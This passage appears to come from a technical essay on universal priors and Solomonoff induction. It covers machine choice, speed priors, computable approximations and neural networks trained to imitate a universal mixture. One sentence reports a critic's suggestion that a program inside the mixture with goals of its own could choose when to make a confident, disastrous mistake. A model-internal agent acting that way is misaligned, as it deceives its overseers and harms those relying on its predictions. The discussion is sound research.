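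A universal machine with the same bias is easy to build. Let V print a million 1s and then 0s forever if its input begins with 0, and let it run the rest of the input as U would if the input begins with 1. Translating a program from U to V adds only one bit, but the switch to 0s now gets half of the prior. Suppose that "always 1" takes 10 bits on U and therefore 11 on V, and ignore all other hypotheses. After a million 1s, the predictor on V gives another 1 a probability of only about 0.1%, because both hypotheses predicted every observation so far and their relative weights haven't changed. If a 1 does arrive, it rules out the switch, and the predictor's log loss on that observation is about 10 bits.

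The limit on total error applies to the sum of the log losses, so it still allows a very large loss on a single prediction. A total of 100 bits could come from a hundred predictions that each gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, or from one prediction that gave it a probability of 2^-100. A designer might tolerate the hundred small errors but find the single confident one disastrous.

Even without such a rule, a universal predictor gives some weight to grue-like hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n 1s in a row, the probability of a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A 0 is more likely after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description. Both probabilities are very small, and the sum of the probabilities over all n is finite.

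*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a learner has to find a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 and sees that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits all three points, and it sends 0 to 9. The first function belongs to the family of 361 straight lines, and the second belongs to a family of 361 functions that begin with x³ − 4x². Neither the data nor the sizes of the families favour the straight lines, so the preference has to come from the learner.

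### Can we rule out the bad machines?

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are unnatural. A programmer can make a long random string look simple by adding a one-letter command that prints it, but once the program is translated into the processor's own code, it still contains the whole string. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. The test is also too lenient. It excludes a machine with a thousand random digits built in, but the grue machine passes because its extra rule is short.

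Markus Müller tried to remove the circularity in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starting from the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to imitate. He considered a process in which a computer receives random input until the input makes it imitate another computer, which then receives random input in turn. If this process settled into a steady pattern, the share of time spent on each computer would provide a weight that did not depend on the starting point. Müller proved that no steady pattern exists for the set of all computers. He adds that the reason for this failure suggests that every other attempt to get rid of the constants must fail too, though restricting the set of computers may remove some of the dependence on the choice of computer.

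Müller later worked with the constants instead. In *Law without law* (2017), he picks an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the fact that any other would change the probabilities by at most a constant factor. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), this is standard practice in algorithmic information theory, where researchers prove only theorems that hold on every universal machine. For example, on any such machine, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s grows. But the probability of another 1 after exactly twenty 1s depends on the machine, and a working AI needs numbers of that kind.

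Rathmanner and Hutter accept that short data come with no guarantee. For any short string and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. Sterkenburg explains that how much this matters depends on whether the machines or the string are chosen first. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per digit vanishes as the strings get longer. But if the string is fixed first, one can pick machines that make the difference as large as one likes. A designer who commits to a machine before seeing the data is in the better position, but still has to ask how large the constant is.

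### How long are real translators?

Some researchers have replaced the unspecified constants with numbers. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several tiny universal machines for this purpose. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, uses two very sparse programming notations: lambda calculus, which builds everything from functions, and combinatory logic, which needs only two basic commands. Megill reports in *34-byte Universal Machine* that Tromp wrote a universal machine in combinatory logic in 272 bits, compared with 5,495 bits for one that Roger Penrose gave in a popular book. Tromp reports in the notes to his International Obfuscated C Code Contest entry that his interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in the same language, takes 232 bits. On a related machine, Justine (2022) got a self-interpreter down to 170 bits.

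These figures measure how briefly a language can describe itself, not how long a translator between two languages must be. Tromp's contest entry contains such a translator, because its 650 bytes of C can run any program in binary lambda calculus. If a prior measured hypotheses by the length of their C source code, each would therefore be at most 5,200 bits longer than in Tromp's notation. A translator in the other direction would have to implement all of C's rules and would probably be much longer.

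How much data it takes to make up 5,200 bits depends on the hypotheses being compared. If one predicts a run of 1s and the other a fair coin, 5,200 digits are enough. Telling a 51% coin from a fair one takes about 18 million tosses. Potapov and Rodionov warn that the data needed to overcome a poor choice of machine can be extremely large in practice. They conclude that a designer should choose the machine deliberately and use it to build in knowledge of our world.

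### Putting existing knowledge in front of the data

Rathmanner and Hutter prefer to prepend that knowledge, y, to the AI's observations, x. In the extreme case, y contains all of science, so the AI never has to predict from a short string.

Their bound on future errors shows how much this can help. After n digits, the expected remaining error is at most

(K(μ | data so far) + K(n)) × ln 2

plus a constant, where K(μ | data so far) is the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine gets the data as extra input. Suppose that a source sends the same picture over and over, and that the picture takes a million bits to describe. Before any data arrive, the limit on total error is proportional to a million. After one copy of the picture, the program for μ only has to say "repeat that", and the limit becomes very small.

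Existing knowledge also removes the odd biases of many machines. The grue machine's special rule prints a million 1s, so any realistic y rules it out immediately. But suppose a machine reads one extra bit, and if that bit is 0, it runs the rest of its program as U would but flips every digit after the trillionth. This machine initially gives every regularity equal odds of continuing past that point or breaking down there, and a y shorter than a trillion digits doesn't change those odds. The combined string yx is also finite, so for any given continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter's reply works if the designer's machine has no built-in rule of this sort, which is reasonable to expect, but they don't prove it.

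### Mixing over machines and choosing a vantage point

Another response is to average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this by putting a second prior, a hyperprior, on the machines. The prediction is the weighted average of the predictions on each machine, and data shift weight towards machines on which the data were probable. Young designed the method for collections of separate documents. Joining them into one string, as prefixing does, may add information that the documents don't contain, such as the order in which somebody sorted them. The hierarchical method instead multiplies the probabilities that a machine gives to each document, so their order makes no difference.

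The total excess log loss on a collection is at most −log₂ of the weight the hyperprior gives the machine that generated the collection. If that weight is 2^(−100), the total excess for 10,000 documents is at most 100 bits, or an average of 0.01 bits per document.

Averaging over universal machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. One can build a universal machine that uses its first input bits to select another universal machine and then runs it. If its input bits are coin tosses, this machine produces a mixture over machines. Young proves that, for individual strings, the hierarchical priors are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. The designer now has to choose a hyperprior, and the theory gives no more guidance on that than on the choice of machine.

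Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any learner needs a bias that doesn't come from data, and ask which bias a particular learner can adopt. They propose fixing a universal machine and giving it access to all the information the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the internet. They call this the learner's information vantage point. A hypothesis then counts as simple if a short program can express it using that information. An interpreter that appears somewhere in the snapshot can be specified by its address. In a petabyte of data, an address takes about 100 bits in one of the codes they describe, so specifying Tromp's interpreter would take roughly 100 bits instead of 5,200.

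One theorem is that another predictor can beat this one, beyond a constant, only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. A predictor with next year's stock prices in its code would predict them better, but nobody could write it today. A longer program is not better for its length alone, because random digits would make it longer without adding information about the data. Another theorem is that no short program can reliably generate the missing information. Adding more material to the vantage point does not always help, though. A library of every possible book, for example, would be useless because the directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself.

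This is probably the most practical proposal for a designer, because it brings the designer's factual knowledge into the written prior without anyone having to state it as probabilities. It guarantees only that no realistic alternative would have done much better, and Ebtekar and colleagues say that the predictions may be inaccurate. It also captures only what somebody has recorded, so it won't give the AI the designer's distrust of grue-like hypotheses if the snapshot contains no trace of that distrust.

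### What the designer can rely on

Few designers hold a genuine prior that is exactly a universal prior on some other machine, but the argument doesn't require it. Rathmanner and Hutter show that for any computable mixture ξ, the universal predictor's expected total log loss exceeds ξ's by at most K(ξ) bits plus a constant, even if the true source is uncomputable. Suppose ξ is the designer's genuine prior and a one-megabyte program could in principle express it. Even if nobody writes that program, its existence limits the total excess to about 8 million bits, or at most about a thousandth of a bit per digit after 8 billion digits.

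The proof uses only domination, a point Sterkenburg makes against those who credit the theory's success to its preference for simplicity. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a set of weights, and any weights work if every hypothesis gets a positive one. An error in the weights therefore adds only a constant to a predictor's loss, whereas a missing hypothesis can add an unlimited amount, because no positive fraction of its probability remains in the mixture. The predictor also has to use the exact value of the mixture, which no program can calculate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument rules out any computable substitute that succeeds on every computable sequence.

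## Does the insensitivity survive once the prior must be computable?

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defenses of universal priors are incompatible. The first answers the charge that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by pointing out that predictors on different machines merge as data accumulate. The second is that a computer can approximate a universal prior even though it can't compute one. But only the exact priors are sure to merge. An AI that runs an approximation has a different prior, and two approximations may disagree forever.

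The approximations could come from different machines, or from one machine and two ways of cutting the computation short, so they could still differ even if we found the right machine. Sterkenburg explains why an approximation loses the guarantee. Anyone who issues a prediction must decide when to stop computing. If a program can make that decision, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, no machine could carry out the procedure. Calling a prior an approximation also means little, because every computable predictor approximates some universal prior, such as one defined by a universal machine that runs only that predictor within the chosen limits on time and length.

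### Building a sequence that defeats a predictor

Putnam's construction works on any computable predictor. For example, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1 if k of the first n digits are 1s. The construction builds a sequence by computing this probability at each step and adding the less likely digit, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Digit to write |
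|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is 010101…, which is easy to continue. Laplace's rule gives the first six digits a probability of 1/140, lower than the 1/64 they would get from guessing by fair coin toss.

The designer could repair the rule by giving half of the prior to "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0". The repaired predictor initially gives 1 a probability of 1/4, so the construction now starts with 1, which rules out the new hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The sequence continues 10010101…, and the repaired predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2. Another repair would lead to another such sequence.

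Any computable predictor gives the first n digits of its defeating sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and write the digit with the lower predicted probability each time. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor fails on a fairly simple sequence. The exact universal prior avoids this failure because no program can compute its predictions, so no program can produce its defeating sequence. Few natural processes would behave like a defeating sequence, but a rival with a copy of the AI's code could produce one on purpose.

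Neth grants that an agent would avoid the dilemma if it really held an exact prior and used the approximation only to estimate that prior's probabilities, but doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can neither represent nor act on. The doubt is reasonable for an AI, because even if a designer stores the exact formula in its memory, the AI will act on the numbers it manages to compute.

Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal logic of induction, which assigned probabilities to sentences. Putnam wanted such a logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how these demands conflict once the language includes arithmetic. If a prior gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, no formula of arithmetic can define it, so no program can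 compute it. They also develop a weaker framework, based on what one can prove, which allows priors that arithmetic can define but still none that a program can compute.

### Agreement or maximal disagreement

A computable prior must give zero probability to its own defeating sequence, but it may give a positive probability to another prior's defeating sequence. The merging theorem then doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover a predictor that rules out something the other considers possible. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) covers this case. Suppose two agents, P and Q, receive the same growing evidence, which would eventually settle every question, and Q never has to update on something that it considered impossible but P considered possible. Then P must be certain that the two will either merge or polarise (approach a total variation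 distance of 1, the maximum). If Q rules out anything to which P gives a positive probability, P must also give polarisation a positive probability.

For example, suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and Q gives probability one to the digits being fair coin tosses. P is the same, except that it gives a one in a million chance to "always 0", so their total variation distance is one in a million. If the device prints twenty 0s, P's probability for "always 0" rises to about 51%, and after forty it exceeds 99.999%. Q still gives probability zero to all later digits being 0. If a 1 ever appears, P's probability for "always 0" falls to zero, and P and Q give identical predictions from then on. In advance, P gives polarisation a probability of one in a million, and Q gives it zero.

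Shared evidence can also increase disagreement even when nobody assigns a probability of zero. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people assign an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both expect a coin toss to be fair. They agree that the chance of a match is 50%, where a match means that the coin lands heads and the event happens, or the coin lands tails and it doesn't. After they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. Learning whether the event had happened would end this disagreement, whereas no evidence can change a probability of zero.

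Polarisation can be harmless. With the two priors over a coin's bias, the distance can approach 1 while their predictions for the next toss hardly differ. Two approximations also cannot polarise if both include the true source, because both then merge with it. Neth shows that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, but gives no example of two practical approximations that fail to agree.

We could restore the guarantee by accepting only approximations that rule out the same things. Neth objects that they would then all rule out some computable sequences before any evidence comes in, whereas a universal prior was meant to rule out none. But how much a designer loses depends on which sequences the approximations rule out.

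### Setting limits in advance

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes accepting the exclusions. The proposed prior sets a maximum program length N and a maximum running time T, gives every string of N bits the same probability, and ignores any program that runs longer than T. A program of k bits then gets a weight of 2^(−k), as in the toy machine with 1,024 input strings.

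This prior is computable, and the old limit on total log loss still holds for every predictor that fits within N and T. If such a predictor takes k bits to write, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most k bits. The proof is the same, and Sterkenburg states the theorem for any pool of predictors.

Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that makes the mixture lose at least one bit on every digit, but the program for that sequence has to run the whole mixture, which takes far longer than T. By the theorem, each predictor in the pool must lose nearly as much on the sequence, so the designer couldn't have done much better by picking one of them instead.

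In answer to Neth, then, the insensitivity survives among predictors that fit the limits. Changing the universal machine makes programs longer and slower, so a program that barely fits on one machine may not fit on another. A designer can allow for this by raising both limits so that the new mixture includes everything in the old one. Two designers may still disagree forever about data that no program within their limits predicts well.

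The computing time is a bigger obstacle. If N is only 100 bits and T is a million steps, trying every string takes about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years for one prediction. Adding a bit to N doubles the time. If expressing the designer's real prior took a one-megabyte program, N would have to be at least 8 million bits.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a version that needs less computation, which *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares with its own method. In Vovk's mixture, the maximum program length grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the maximum running time grows as a fixed polynomial, such as n³ after n digits. If programs may have 2 log₂ n bits, for example, there are only n² of them, or about a million after a thousand digits. The whole mixture therefore runs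 in polynomial time. But the designer has to choose the polynomial at the start, and if the true source needs n⁴ steps when the limit is n³, more data won't bring it into the mixture.

### Discounting slow programs

One can also give slow programs less weight instead of excluding them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2002 under the name "speed prior". It uses a search that runs in phases. In phase i, every program of length up to i bits gets 2 to the power of (i − length) steps. In phase 3, programs of one bit get four steps, programs of two bits get two, and programs of three bits get one. In the next phase these allowances double. The prior gives more weight to strings that are produced in early phases, which favours programs that are both short and fast.

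Filan and colleagues define a variant with a simpler formula. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, then

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs that print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution, just as adding one bit to its length does. All the strings that no program can print within a billion steps together get a probability of at most one in a billion.

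Suppose a rule takes 50 bits to write and n² steps to print n digits. The exact universal prior's total log loss on its output is at most 50 bits. The speed prior's bound also includes the logarithm of the running time, so it is about 90 bits after a million digits and 130 after a trillion. This bound grows so slowly that the average loss per digit still goes to zero. Filan and colleagues prove that, on any sequence that some program can print in polynomial time, the number of errors their prior makes grows at most logarithmically. They also prove that, on random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the expected number of errors beyond those of a predictor that knows the source grows no faster than √(n log n).

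Schmidhuber's original prior has the same kind of bound for sequences without randomness. But it in effect counts a program's length twice, so the proof fails for random sources. A program that prints n coin tosses must contain about n bits. Counting them twice adds about one bit per toss, so the bound on errors grows as fast as the data. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior really does predict random sources less well, but they leave the question open.

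The prior with the better guarantee costs more to compute:

| Speed prior | Proven to predict well | Upper bound on computing time | The same bound, if a polynomial-time program generates the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's | Non-random sequences that take polynomial time to compute | Exponential in the number of digits | Polynomial |
| Filan and colleagues' | The same sequences, and random sources with probabilities that take polynomial time to estimate | Doubly exponential | Exponential |

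"Exponential" means that each extra digit multiplies the time by some factor. For 50 digits, the bound for Schmidhuber's prior is roughly 2^100 steps. "Doubly exponential" means that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of digits.

Filan and colleagues use Putnam's construction to show that no algorithm can compute either prior's predictions in polynomial time in general. If one could, another polynomial-time program could use it to print a sequence in which each digit is the one to which the prior gives the lower probability. The prior would err at every digit of that sequence, yet it would also have to make few errors, because it predicts all sequences printable in polynomial time well. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence of a certain difficulty must therefore be harder to compute than any of those sequences. The same reasoning shows why the exact universal prior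 is uncomputable, and Sterkenburg notes that it also applies at every higher level of uncomputability.

Speed priors also show that an infinite sequence can have probability zero without being hard to predict. No program can print n digits in fewer than n steps, so Filan and colleagues' formula gives any string of n digits a probability of at most 1/n, and any infinite sequence a probability of zero. The prior still predicts many of these sequences well, because the probability of their first n digits falls only polynomially as n grows. The probability of a defeating sequence at least halves with every digit.

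### Is our universe too expensive to include?

Another commenter in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* objected that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it exactly would take an enormous amount of computing. The remaining hypotheses would not be scientific theories in the usual sense. The mixture would work only because it had searched a huge number of programs and found one that happened to predict well.

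The objection applies more to a fixed limit than to a speed prior. Suppose simulating our universe up to the present took 10^120 steps. Any limit that a designer could use in practice would exclude that simulation. Filan and colleagues' speed prior would divide its weight by 10^120, a penalty of about 400 bits. That is much less than the 5,200 bits that translating between two programming languages may take, and evidence could overcome the penalty. But somebody would still have to run the simulation to find out what it predicts, so in practice it would contribute nothing to the AI's predictions.

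The commenter who proposed the limits replied that scientists don't run exact simulations either, and that most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but the gas law gives its pressure in a line of arithmetic. The bound on log loss supports this reply, because if a program that needs little computation predicts nearly as well as the exact laws would, the mixture will too.

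The mixture can't make up the difference between the exact laws and the best program that runs within the compute limit. If the laws would give actual outcomes a probability of 0.9 and the best such program gives them 0.8, the program loses about 0.17 bits more on each observation, however much data comes in. This is hardly a fault in the prior, since no predictor in the pool that runs within the limit would avoid the loss.

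The critic also pointed out that when we compare theories, we count the complexity of the theory and not of all the approximations people use to apply it. This matters most when conditions change. The gas law fails when a gas is close to becoming a liquid. Someone who believed that gases consist of molecules that attract one another could expect this failure without simulating any molecules. If the mixture contained only a gas law fitted to warm air, it would not predict the failure. A program that stated the laws of physics and derived their consequences could predict it with little computation, but the program would be longer than a fitted formula, so the formula would have more weight on data from warm air alone.

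Models that need little compute are probably enough for prediction in familiar conditions, and the designer should worry more about unfamiliar conditions. The bound on total loss doesn't help much there, because it still allows one confident and disastrous mistake. According to the critic, a program with goals of its own could even choose when to make that mistake. A penalty for slow programs may give some protection against this.

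### Worlds that no program describes

Even with all the limits removed, the prior would leave out some hypotheses. In the mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagines that aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem. Each box reports whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do for all programs. A free sample passes every test scientists can devise. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior, which gives such boxes probability zero, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance and forbids the purchase.

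Dai argues that a person would eventually come to believe the aliens, so the universal prior doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction. A prior based on more powerful computers, which could solve the halting problem for ordinary ones, would have a similar problem. It would assign zero probability to boxes that solve the halting problem for the more powerful computers. Dai had earlier proposed measuring complexity by the length of a description in set theory instead of the length of a program. That prior assigns zero probability to a device that can tell whether any statement of set theory is true, because such a device has no finite description in set theory.

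Dai's later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, adds an argument based on Berry's paradox. For any prior P, "the first string to which P gives a probability below some tiny number" is a short description of a string, so Dai thinks a good prior should give that string a higher probability. If P is computable, a program can search for the string, and a universal prior will give it a higher probability. If P is the universal prior itself, no program can compute P or carry out the search, so the short description doesn't provide a short program. Commenters concluded that there is no contradiction. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics rules out a device for finding the string.

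A commenter on the same post gave the best answer to the story about the aliens. The universal prior includes the strategy of trusting the box, even though it contains no hypothesis on which the box really solves the halting problem. A short program can read the box's answers as part of the data and predict that the scientists won't see a program stop if the box has said it will run forever. Suppose that the scientists test one program an hour, that about half of the programs stop during the test, and that the box is right about all of them. A predictor that ignores the box loses about one bit per test. If the trusting program is 200 bits longer, it catches up after about 200 tests, or a little over eight days. The AI would then expect the box to keep passing, and could recommend buying more.

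Another commenter pointed out that the AI never has to update on something it gave probability zero. It sees only finitely many answers, and the universal prior gives every finite string a positive probability. In Dai's story, the AI is wrong to treat the sample's record as pure luck, because it has better explanations than luck, even though the true one isn't among them.

These answers fit the general theorem. Sterkenburg thinks it hard to judge whether nature is computable, but the bound on the exact mixture's log loss holds whatever produced the data. If people's own methods of prediction are computable, they can't do much better than the mixture even in an uncomputable world and, like the AI, couldn't work out the box's answers in advance.

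Besides good predictions, Dai wants a method that gives such devices a positive probability, or a principled reason for giving them zero. Leaving them out makes little difference for an AI whose goals concern only its observations, but it matters more if the goals refer to what exists. Suppose the designer wants the AI to treat a world with a genuine halting oracle differently from one with a very good imitation. The designer's real prior may give both worlds a positive probability, but the written prior has no hypothesis for the oracle, and no number of correct answers from the box will add one.

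## How accurate must an approximation be?

A real AI can only approximate the universal mixture, so its probabilities will always be slightly off. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that the harm from this error depends on the prior weight of the source that produces the data. A small error that hardly matters when the weight is large can cause a huge number of bad predictions when the weight is small, even on a source that the exact mixture would have learned quickly.

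### Dividing the error by the weight

Li and Teng measure an approximation by η, its KL divergence from the mixture. This is how many more bits of log loss the approximation incurs than the mixture, on average, over a whole sequence drawn from the mixture. Training a neural network to minimise log loss on such sequences amounts to making η small.

Now let the data come from one particular source, to which the mixture gives the prior weight w. The theorem limits the approximation's total squared error, the same sum of 2e² as in Solomonoff's bound, to

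1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For a source of weight 2^(−30), Solomonoff's bound limits the exact mixture's total error to about 21. If η is 0.001, the first term in the brackets is 30, but the second is 0.001 × 2^30, or about a million.

We divide the average excess by w because all of the excess may fall on sequences from this source. If the source has a weight of 2^(−30), it produces about one in a billion sequences drawn from the mixture. An average excess of a thousandth of a bit adds up to a million bits over a billion sequences, and that one sequence may account for all of it.

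To keep the second term no larger than the first, η must be at most w × log₂(1/w). That is about 3 × 10^(−8) bits for a source of weight 2^(−30), and about 4 × 10^(−14) bits for one of weight 2^(−50). Each extra bit in the description of a source roughly halves the permitted error. For a source that takes thousands of bits to describe, the permitted error would be too small for any training procedure to achieve, or even to measure.

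The theorem also applies to a computable predictor only up to a chosen length, where η is the gap over that length. If η stayed bounded as the length grew, the total error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's construction rules out. This restriction may not matter much in practice. The sequence Putnam constructs to defeat the predictor only makes η grow, on its own, by about that sequence's prior weight per digit, which is around 2^(−1000) bits for a predictor with a thousand-bit program.

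### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng show that the term η/w is unavoidable by building a predictor whose error is that large. Suppose a source prints 30 irregular digits and then 0s forever, and the mixture gives those 30 digits a probability of 2^(−30). The predictor copies the mixture except after those 30 digits, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next N digits, as long as 0s keep coming.

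Replacing a prediction with a coin toss loses at most one bit on average, and about one sequence in a billion begins with the 30 digits. Replacing N predictions after those digits therefore adds at most N × 2^(−30) to η. If η is 0.001, N can be 1,073,741. The chosen source always produces the 30 digits, so the predictor then uses coin tosses for over a million digits that are all 0. Each one adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 537,000.

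The example needs a source whose weight is about as large as the probability of its opening digits. Li and Teng prove that a universal mixture contains infinitely many such sources. There are 2^n strings of n digits, and their probabilities sum to at most one, so at least one has a probability of 2^(−n) or less. A program that prints this string and then 0s takes about n bits, plus a few more to state where the string ends. Those few bits would leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds. Li and Teng remove it by using strings that start with n 1s and a 0, which mark the length of what follows.

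Nobody would build such a predictor on purpose, and like the notched priors of Owhadi and colleagues, it is designed around the data that expose it. But training wouldn't remove the fault, because correcting it would lower the average loss by at most a thousandth of a bit. Testing would be unlikely to find it, because a sample of 6,000 sequences from the mixture has about a six-in-a-million chance of including one that begins with the 30 digits.

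### Small errors on average

Li and Teng prove, however, that the approximation's total error, averaged over sources drawn from the prior, exceeds the exact mixture's by at most η ln 2, or 0.0007 when η is 0.001. The rare-prefix example is consistent with this, since an error of 537,000 on a source of weight 2^(−30) adds only 0.0005 to the average.

The proof uses an identity about squared distances. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses assign probabilities of 1 and 0.5 to the next digit being a 1. The mixture gives 0.75, and its average squared distance from the two hypotheses is 0.0625. If an approximation gives 0.65, its average squared distance is 0.0725. The difference is 0.01, which is the square of the approximation's distance from the mixture. Summing over all digits and histories shows that the average excess error is the approximation's total squared distance from the mixture,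 however many sources there are. Averaging the single-source bound η/w doesn't give this result, because weighting it by w gives η for every source, and the sum over infinitely many sources is infinite.

The same proof limits how common the bad cases can be. If η is 0.001, the sources on which the approximation's total squared distance from the mixture is 1 or more have a combined prior weight of at most 0.0007. A designer who trusted the written prior could reasonably accept that risk if all errors of the same size did equal harm.

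*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on networks as universal predictors, blurs the distinction between average loss and loss on a single source. It writes a network's loss on a source as the sum of the source's own randomness, the extra loss from predicting with the mixture instead of the true source, and the gap between the mixture and the network. The sum is correct on average over the prior but not for each source. In the rare-prefix example, the sum would be about 30 bits, while the actual loss is more than a million.

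Even the average result depends on how one measures error. It holds for squared error and log loss, but Li and Teng give a counterexample for squared Hellinger error, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose a device has a 3/4 chance of printing only 1s and a 1/4 chance of printing only 0s. The mixture gives a probability of 0.75 that the first digit is 1, but the prediction with the lowest average Hellinger error is 0.9. Moving the prediction slightly further from 0.9 therefore increases the error in proportion to the square root of η. At η = 0.0001, the increase is about 0.002, nearly twenty times η.

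### How a wrong prior multiplies the error

Averaging over the written prior is the wrong test for a designer whose genuine prior is different. Li and Teng have a theorem for predictors that are trained under one prior and tested under another, and it fits this case if the training prior is the written prior w and the test prior is the genuine prior g. Suppose that g(h) is at most C × w(h) for every source h, so the written prior never underrates a source by more than a factor of C. Averaged over sources drawn from g, the approximation's total error exceeds that of the designer's own exact mixture by at most

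ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

| C | Limit with no approximation error | Limit with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2^10 | 7 | 28 |
| 2^20 | 14 | 7,900 |
| 2^30 | 21 | 7.5 million |

If the AI runs the exact mixture, underrating a source by a factor of a billion adds at most 21 to the error, because evidence corrects the underrating. With an approximation, the AI has to process that evidence in situations to which the written prior assigns almost no probability, which is where a small η guarantees least. Either fault is tolerable alone, since underrating adds at most 21 and approximation at most 0.007, but together they allow an error of millions.

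The problem remains even if the designer also considers the underrated source unlikely. Suppose the genuine prior gives it one chance in a thousand and the written prior gives it a billionth of that. The lower weight makes the permitted error in that source a thousand times larger, which cancels the designer's factor of one in a thousand, so the expected error is still of order Cη.

Changing the universal machine can make C large. If the complexities of all sources on two machines differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng show that C is at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in complexity, and the other from rescaling each set of weights to sum to one. Their bound on the excess error is of order c + 4^c × η. For the exact mixture, only the c term remains, which is why the invariance theorem makes the choice of machine look harmless. With the 100-bit translators of the earlier example,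 the bound multiplies an approximation's η by 4^100, or about 10^60. The rescaling may make little difference, but even 2^100 is about 10^30. The bound is still the same for all sources and for sequences of any length, but it is far too large to be useful.

A large C shows that severe failures are possible, but not that they are likely. The theorem uses only an approximation's average gap, and a network that has learned a general rule may apply it correctly even in situations that were very rare in training. Finding out whether networks do this requires experiments.

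### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks to imitate a universal prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output from an alphabet of 17. The networks learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it. In the ideal limit, a network trained this way would match the mixture of all programs within those bounds, without running any programs to make its predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five network designs, each in three sizes, and trained each network for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step.

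Grau-Moya and colleagues couldn't measure η, because nobody can compute the exact mixture even with these limits. They compared each network's loss with an upper bound on the mixture's loss, obtained from the length of the program that had generated the sequence. All the networks did better than this bound on 6,000 test sequences, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But they note that the bound is loose. It is based on a single program, while the mixture includes every program with the same output, so a network can beat the bound and still be far from the mixture. The loss also rose with the length of the generating program, but we would expect the same of the exact mixture, so we can't tell from this how much of the loss came from approximation.

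For simpler families of sources, a network's predictions can be compared with those of the exact mixture. Context tree weighting computes this mixture for sources in which the next digit depends on a limited number of recent ones. The largest Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, matched its performance on sequences of the length used in training. In an earlier experiment that Genewein and colleagues review, networks learned to predict flips of coins whose bias changed at unannounced times. Their total loss over 256 digits was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's.

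This accuracy is impressive, but not high enough to guarantee good predictions for rare sources. Suppose a network approximated a universal mixture equally well. Its total squared error over 256 digits could not exceed 512, even if every prediction were confident and wrong. For any source with a weight below about 2^(−15), or one in 33,000, Li and Teng's bound is above 512, so it rules out no possible error.

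The clearest failures came on longer sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on 256 symbols and tested them on 1,024. The Transformers' predictions deteriorated very rapidly after symbol 256, often becoming ten times worse than those of other networks. Context tree weighting doesn't have this problem. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the cause may be the way these Transformers encoded positions, since training included none beyond 256. Training gave no weight to what happens after that point, so η doesn't restrict the predictions there. Li and Teng assume equal training and test lengths in their theorems for trained networks, and list longer sequences as an open problem.

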